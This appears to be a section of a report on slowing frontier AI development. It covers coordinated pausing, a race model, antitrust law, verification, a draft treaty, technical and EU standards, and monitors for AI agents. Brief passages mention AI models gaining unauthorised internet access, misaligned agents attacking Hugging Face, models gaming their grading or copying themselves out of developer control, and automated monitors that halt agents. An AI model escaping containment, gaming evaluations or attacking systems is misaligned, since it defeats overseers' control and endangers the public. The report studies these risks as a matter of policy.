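The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought pragmatic safeguards would more than halve the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive races. The most direct remedy for a race is *pacing*, slowing or pausing frontier AI development under conditions that several developers share. Pacing would give researchers more time to find out whether their models seek influence or game their grading, though it would do less to keep firms from handing more work to the AI they already have.

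### Acting alone

Any developer could slow down alone, but that might not help. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* discusses *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. It argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint pause. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

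Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause training for six months, but no lab paused. None of them could be confident that the others would follow, as the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

OpenAI has since stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

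OpenAI used the September pause to make repairs. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company writes that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

A leading developer can evidently stop on its own when it has a specific fault to fix. It is less clear that it could pause for long without falling too far behind its rivals. According to figures Anthropic cites, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a rival kept working, the tasks its models could complete would become about 6% longer during the eleven-day September pause, but almost three times as long over six months.

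### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities determine how dangerous the race is:

- **The number of teams**, $n$.
- **Capability**, $c$, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
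- **Safety**, $s$, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
- **Enmity**, $e$, is how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Each team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$.

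The parameter $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If $\mu$ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If $\mu$ is close to 0, the outcome of the race depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team drops.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability $1/n$. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster.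 At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this gives a number above 1, teams choose total safety. With $\mu = 2$ and full enmity, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%, compared with zero for two teams.

The table gives the chance of disaster for $\mu = 2$, worked out from the paper's formulas.

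| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| **Only its own** | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them always makes it safer, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. With $\mu = 5$ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

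The surprising result is that knowledge is dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the next team is. Call the leader's advantage in capability $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team must take fewer precautions than the leader by at least that amount. It stops being worth the risk when the leader's own safety is down to

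$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival can therefore sustain a safety level of only 0.3, compared with 0.6 if the enmity were half as strong.

Parties to an agreement have to learn something about one another to know whether it is working, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from teams knowing how capable the others are. The teams in the model have made no promises that anyone could check. Under an agreement, inspectors could report that a company was within the agreed limits without revealing how good its models were. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

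The model assumes a single race with a single winner, so it leaves out a lot, including the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe and the possibility that teams learn from a near miss. It is mainly useful for showing that teams can all want safety and choose sensibly, yet together produce a high chance of disaster.

### How large a penalty would be enough?

A simpler calculation shows what an agreement has to do. Two developers each choose to hold back or race. The numbers are illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for each developer.

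| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, like the earlier example of two firms with obedient AI. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1.

Now suppose they agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a developer that races with probability $p$ and impose a fine $F$. The expected penalty is $pF$. If B holds back, A compares 3 with $4 - pF$. If B races, A compares 0 with $1 - pF$. In both cases holding back is better when

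$$pF > 1$$

For restraint to be the better choice with a fine of 5, inspectors need to catch cheating more than 20% of the time. With a fine of 2, they need to catch it more than 50% of the time. With a fine of 1 or less, restraint isn't the better choice even if cheating is certain to be caught.

Mistaken accusations raise the share of cheating that inspectors must catch, because developers that hold back also risk a fine. If inspectors wrongly fine 5% of those developers and the fine is 5, they must catch more than 25% of real cheating.

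The size of the gain from cheating matters much more. Anthropic writes that whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead". If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 17 to deter a developer whose rival was holding back. A fine of 5 would not be enough even if inspectors caught every violation. A large enough penalty would probably have to take away the lead, for example by cutting off the violator's supply of chips or stopping it from selling the new model.

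### From a pause to a pace

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It would also require rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. In reply, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the premise. The project has published research against the claim that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

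In late July, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text they signed calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

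Some signatories thought this did not go far enough, or made their support conditional. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about introducing it. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

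By mid-August, frontier AI development seemed to have gone quiet. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI developers had not formally agreed to do either.

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the labs to negotiate it jointly and third parties to be able to verify it. They did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their one-page statement leaves the limits, triggers and penalties to the labs.

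Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
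3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In this view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

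Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He argued that if they didn't, the proposal was just another attempt to write regulation in their own favour. The companies can fairly reply, based on the race model, that a developer that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival. But they could take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

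Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a lot of money at stake. Both had been heading for record share sales, although OpenAI had just postponed its own, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

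The closest thing to a joint agreement that followed was the White House accord of 29 September, which six AI companies signed. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and falls short of a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

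By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic took some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Common limits on speed were still a proposal nearly three months after the lawmakers' appeal.

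The aim had also become more modest. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A slowdown may be easier to negotiate than a halt because nobody has to give up all progress, but it is harder to police because inspectors have to measure how fast a company is advancing instead of whether it has stopped.

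*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports several of the policies but objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes to stay near the front of AI development and lead on safety, so that rivals copy its practices. Mowshowitz argues that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

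### Pausing when a model fails a test

A more detailed design had existed for three years. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers should pause in response to what they find in a model, instead of on a fixed date. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks.
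2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step distinguishes this scheme from OpenAI's pauses. A company that reports a failure loses time, but so do its rivals, so it can report honestly without falling behind. The scheme also requires nothing until there is evidence of danger, provided that the tests can measure it.

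In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is getting developers to look hard enough for them. A company that expects a failed test to stop the whole industry has a reason to test lightly, and its rivals may want it to. An outside auditor would help, and embedded evaluators might too.

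### Could a joint pause be illegal?

Any agreement between companies that is strong enough to hold might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

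Felstead finds that the risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version of coordinated pausing | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| **Shared auditor** | An auditor that every developer hires under a separate contract | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output |
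| **Formal agreement** | The developers, under commitments to one another | High, and a court might condemn it per se |

Commitments, a duty to notify the other participants, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause effective. In court, they would also help prove that competitors had made an agreement and show its terms. In the calculation above, restraint is the better choice only if there is a fine and a good chance of detection, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use both as evidence. The lawmakers' framework, which the labs would negotiate jointly and outsiders would verify, has the same problem. A public statement by five legislators gives the labs no legal protection.

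Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good, and the engineers could not reopen that question for their own industry. Felstead allows that a court might treat AI more generously, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Class actions could follow, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies choose not to.

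One of the two main remedies Felstead discusses is new federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on the subject. They could use new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically. This is the quicker of the two remedies, but state attorneys general would still be free to disagree.

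The cleaner remedy is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. A law would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary scheme. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming, though November's elections have since improved its chances.

Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies. If they could discuss their release plans freely in the name of safety, they could also use the discussions to keep prices up or new competitors out. Karpf has a similar worry about self-regulation. This risk is a reason for a narrow exception overseen by a public body.

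### What could inspectors check?

US law can restrain US companies, but an agreement between states needs *verification*, meaning ways for each state to check that the others are complying. For AI, inspectors could look at three things.

Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

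A large training run needs thousands of chips close together, with enough power and cooling to run them. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres, but are much less likely to reveal a small one inside an ordinary building.

Inspectors who find a developer's chips can't tell from that alone whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. They could examine records of the chips' use, or have the developer save copies of a model during training and then rerun a short stretch to see whether the results match. Either method would need to protect trade secrets. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because much of it consists of running the model, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

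Knowing where the chips are matters more to inspectors than checking any one site very often. Suppose a developer secretly uses 2% of the computing time in a registered data centre for forbidden training, and inspectors would recognise it whenever they looked at the right moment. With twelve random checks, their chance of catching it at least once is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 22%, just above the 20% that makes a fine of 5 effective. With 114 checks, the chance is about 90%. But if the training takes place in an unregistered data centre, no number of checks at the registered ones would find it.

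Anthropic thinks even detecting a violation, which is easier than proving compliance, would be much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the inputs to training have many other uses. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but adds that such regimes took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

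### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has written the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition. People could keep using existing AI.

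The draft would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ computing operations. It would also require owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. The monitoring rule helps enforce the training limit, because a hidden cluster just under the size limit could not reach $10^{24}$ operations quickly. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years.

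These limits are strict. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, with about twenty times as much computing power as they would allow. The limits would also become less effective over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed to train a given model each year, then after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 32 times as much. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

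MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty has serious drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the treaty would make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier. They still prefer it because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Someone who thinks the race is much less dangerous than they do could accept everything they say about verification and still reject the treaty. Amodei, who believes careful developers can build powerful AI safely, is in roughly that position.

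### The United States and China

US companies could slow down without a treaty for as long as they stayed ahead. In his September essay, Amodei argues that the lead US companies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China, limits how much companies in democracies can slow down. This closely matches the race model, in which a leader can take safety precautions in proportion to its advantage.

If US developers were nine months ahead and slowed to half the speed of their Chinese rivals, their lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after 18 months. In that time they would have made nine months' worth of progress, so slowing down would have gained them only nine months. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain more, they would need a larger lead or an agreement with China.

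Amodei wants to keep US export controls on chips while seeking coordination on safety. The two aims may conflict. In the race model, export controls increase the leader's advantage, which leaves more room for safety. But if the controls also make each country more hostile to the other's success, they remove some of that room and give China less reason to let inspectors in.

The US government has shown little interest in mandatory limits. At the launch of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any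 form of robust regulation".

China's position is less clear. Berkowitz saw no equivalent there of the American executives' change of position in September. But on 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. In the same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A government that believes this has a reason to want limits on everyone, but the essay does not commit China to accepting any.

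In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in a crisis like Critch's flash war, where neither side has a way to de-escalate after a false alarm. But it doesn't require either country to slow down, and it doesn't let either one check what the other is training.

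## What can technical standards do?

In the second of his three steps, Amodei asks developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. By July 2026, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Nearly all of these standards are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether anyone has a reason to follow them.

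### Four kinds of standard

*Management standards* describe how an organisation should be run. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that it does all this. But the certificate covers only procedures, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

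*Testing standards* specify how to measure a system, so that different people get comparable results. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, explains how to apply general software-testing standards to AI. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are less settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The difference in success rates measures how much the model helps.

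Design choices like group size can decide the result of such a test. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model might make no difference or might help by more than 20 points. With 500 in each group, the margin is about 4 points, and the model clearly helps. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, unless a standard fixed the group size and the result that counts as a failure.

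*Connection standards* let systems from different companies work together. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI models a common way to reach outside data and tools. A November 2025 version added experimental support for long-running tasks. Google launched Agent2Agent in April 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in 2026. It lets agents find one another and hand over work. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it. Both protocols are useful, but they also remove an obstacle to Critch's production web, in which companies have to deal with one another without human involvement.

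*Safety frameworks* are rules that a frontier developer writes for itself. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Under all three, when a model reaches a specified capability, the company has to add safeguards or withhold the model. In November 2026, OpenAI added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

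These frameworks are standards only in a loose sense, because each company has its own and can rewrite it. Mengesha also finds that they treat each hazard separately. None has a clear response to a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety precautions, or to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further.

### How a standard gains force

A new standard starts out as a document for sale. For example, DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells a draft standard on AI risk management for €173.40 and up. A standard gains force when someone imposes consequences for ignoring it.

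Large customers can push suppliers to follow a standard by buying only from those that do. Mengesha proposes using government procurement in a similar way. A public authority would keep a library of possible AI emergencies, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one. Better plans could make a company eligible for government contracts or public computing power. A company that failed to act on its own plan could forfeit a bond.

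Insurers have a direct interest in standards because they pay for accidents. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing of electrical equipment that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on appliances. The start-up AIUC is trying something similar for AI agents, with its own standard, audits against that standard, and insurance for agents that pass.

Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. BSI, the British standards body, advertises lower exposure to liability as a benefit of one AI standard (*BS EN 18286:2026*, 2026). But compliance is rarely a complete defence. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried them, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

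Legislators can also refer to a standard in law. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations and otherwise follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and the European Union has gone much further.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and *harmonised standards* turn them into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how a standard gets its legal effect:

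1. The Commission sends a request to recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts from industry, research and civil society write a draft in a joint committee, JTC 21. Commission officials attend meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.
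4. The Commission compares the published standard with the Act. If the two match, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Providers that follow the standard then enjoy a *presumption of conformity*, so the authorities have to prove that a system breaks the law.

*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) limits the presumption of conformity to requirements that the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. The incentive to follow standards is stronger for remote biometric identification, because a provider can skip an outside assessment only if it follows harmonised standards or similar official specifications.

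The EU has used this method for products since 1985. For AI, the drafting fell behind almost immediately. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were due to begin. A presentation from the standards committee, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

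CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission was calling the standards "long-overdue" by late 2025. In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to let urgent drafts skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the standard's next version. This saves time, but it means publishing standards with known faults uncorrected.

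The first standard, EN 18286, covers *quality management*, the procedures a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything." According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and takes legal effect on 14 October. The Commission could not simply use ISO/IEC 42001 because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's. BSI offers a mapping between the two standards for companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001. The companion standard on risk management was still a draft, with the German consultation open until 11 November.

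The first standard took 41 months from the original request to legal effect. At the rate of progress Anthropic cites, the software tasks AI can complete alone become more than a thousand times as long in that time. A quality management standard can probably remain useful despite this change because it mostly concerns who does what in a company, but a standard that listed specific tests for AI agents would be out of date before it took effect.

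The delay also changed the law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Those in listed areas, such as hiring and law enforcement** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Those in regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

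The regulation lists late standards and the late setup of national authorities among the reasons for the postponement. The consequences may outlast the postponement, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Each month of delay lets providers add more exempt systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

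Critics complain about access as well as speed. Private organisations write these standards, and people usually had to buy them to read them until a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court strengthened the case for free access. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the drafting process was neither transparent nor inclusive enough. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but still called on the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Widening participation makes it harder to speed up drafting, since new participants were one of the causes of the delay.

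The standards so far cover high-risk systems, while general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT come under a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. The code requires a developer to have a written safety framework and to assign four responsibilities within the company, which DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of risk. This gives safety frameworks, which developers invented for themselves, a place in European regulation. The Commission has also begun to follow up on safety incidents, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about them in November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

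### When is a shared rule enough?

Some standards need no enforcement. Suppose two firms each decide whether to adopt a standard, with these illustrative payoffs.

| | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A holds out** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both firms have adopted the standard, a firm that abandons it sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. If neither has, a firm that adopts it alone drops from 2 to 0. Both situations are therefore stable, and two sensible firms could go for years without adopting the standard, even though both would be better off if they did.

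What keeps them there is doubt about each other. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will adopt. Adopting is then worth $4p$ to A on average, and holding out is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, which equals $2 + p$. Adopting is better when

$$4p > 2 + p \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A public standard with a starting date can raise $p$ above two thirds without punishing anyone. Outside incentives help too. If a government contract adds 1 to the payoff of any firm that adopts, each firm needs to be only one-third confident that the other will adopt.

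The more firms a standard needs, the less confident each can be that all the others will adopt it. Suppose ten firms face these payoffs and the standard works only if all of them adopt it. If each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of adopting, the chance that all nine do is only 39%. Each would need a nearly 96% chance of adopting before it became worthwhile for the tenth to adopt. Slow, European-style consensus-building is useful here, because a firm that helped write a standard and watched its rivals agree to it has good reason to expect them to follow it.

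If only one payoff changes, so that a firm holding out against an adopter gets 5 instead of 3, holding out becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between developers. Even complete confidence that the other firm will adopt then gives a firm no reason to adopt. Adopting is always the better choice only if someone imposes an expected penalty of more than 2 for holding out.

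Connection standards mostly resemble the first game, since a protocol is of little use if nobody else adopts it. Expensive safety tests are probably closer to the second, because a developer that skips them saves time and still benefits from the industry reputation that its rivals' testing protects. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That would be sensible in the first game, but in the second it lets one careless developer loosen the rules for the others.

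Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much they needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. An agreed threshold for AI might therefore help even if its exact position were somewhat arbitrary.

### The stock market's circuit breakers

Most of the standards above apply to one organisation or one system at a time, but US stock markets have a rule for interactions between systems. All US stock exchanges stop trading if the S&P 500 share index falls too far below the previous day's close.

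| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| **7%** | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| **13%** | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| **20%** | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Regulators introduced the first version of these *circuit breakers* after the crash of October 1987. By 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. In that year's flash crash the Dow fell by about 9% at its worst, so the breaker did not operate. The present rules use the S&P 500, which fell by about 8.6% that day, enough to set off today's 7% trigger. That trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

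A public number triggers a trading halt automatically, and the halt applies to careful and reckless traders alike, so nobody has to find out who is responsible first. This suits a distributed failure, in which each firm is behaving sensibly and an investigation would take far too long. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash.

A badly chosen trigger can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors probably rushed to sell after the first halt because the two triggers were so close together that they feared the second would soon stop them from selling. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule.

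### Could agents have a circuit breaker?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and halt it or alert a person when something looks wrong. The level of monitoring would depend on the stakes, whether the action can be undone, and the agent's tools and memory. An agent that transfers money would need much closer monitoring than a scheduling assistant. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a poorly tuned monitor can overwhelm its operators with alarms.

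A rough calculation shows why the monitoring has to be selective. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to catch nine or ten harmful actions. If only one action in a hundred is hard to reverse, and all ten harmful ones are in that group, monitoring only that group would cut the false alarms to about 100 a day.

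Watching single agents is still not enough, because a group of individually safe agents can fail. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six ways this can happen. Besides common-cause failures and conflicting aims, agents can pass errors along a chain, misunderstand messages, make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and talk one another into a false consensus. The paper's guidance covers agents within one organisation, and even there Reid and colleagues found no established standards to build on.

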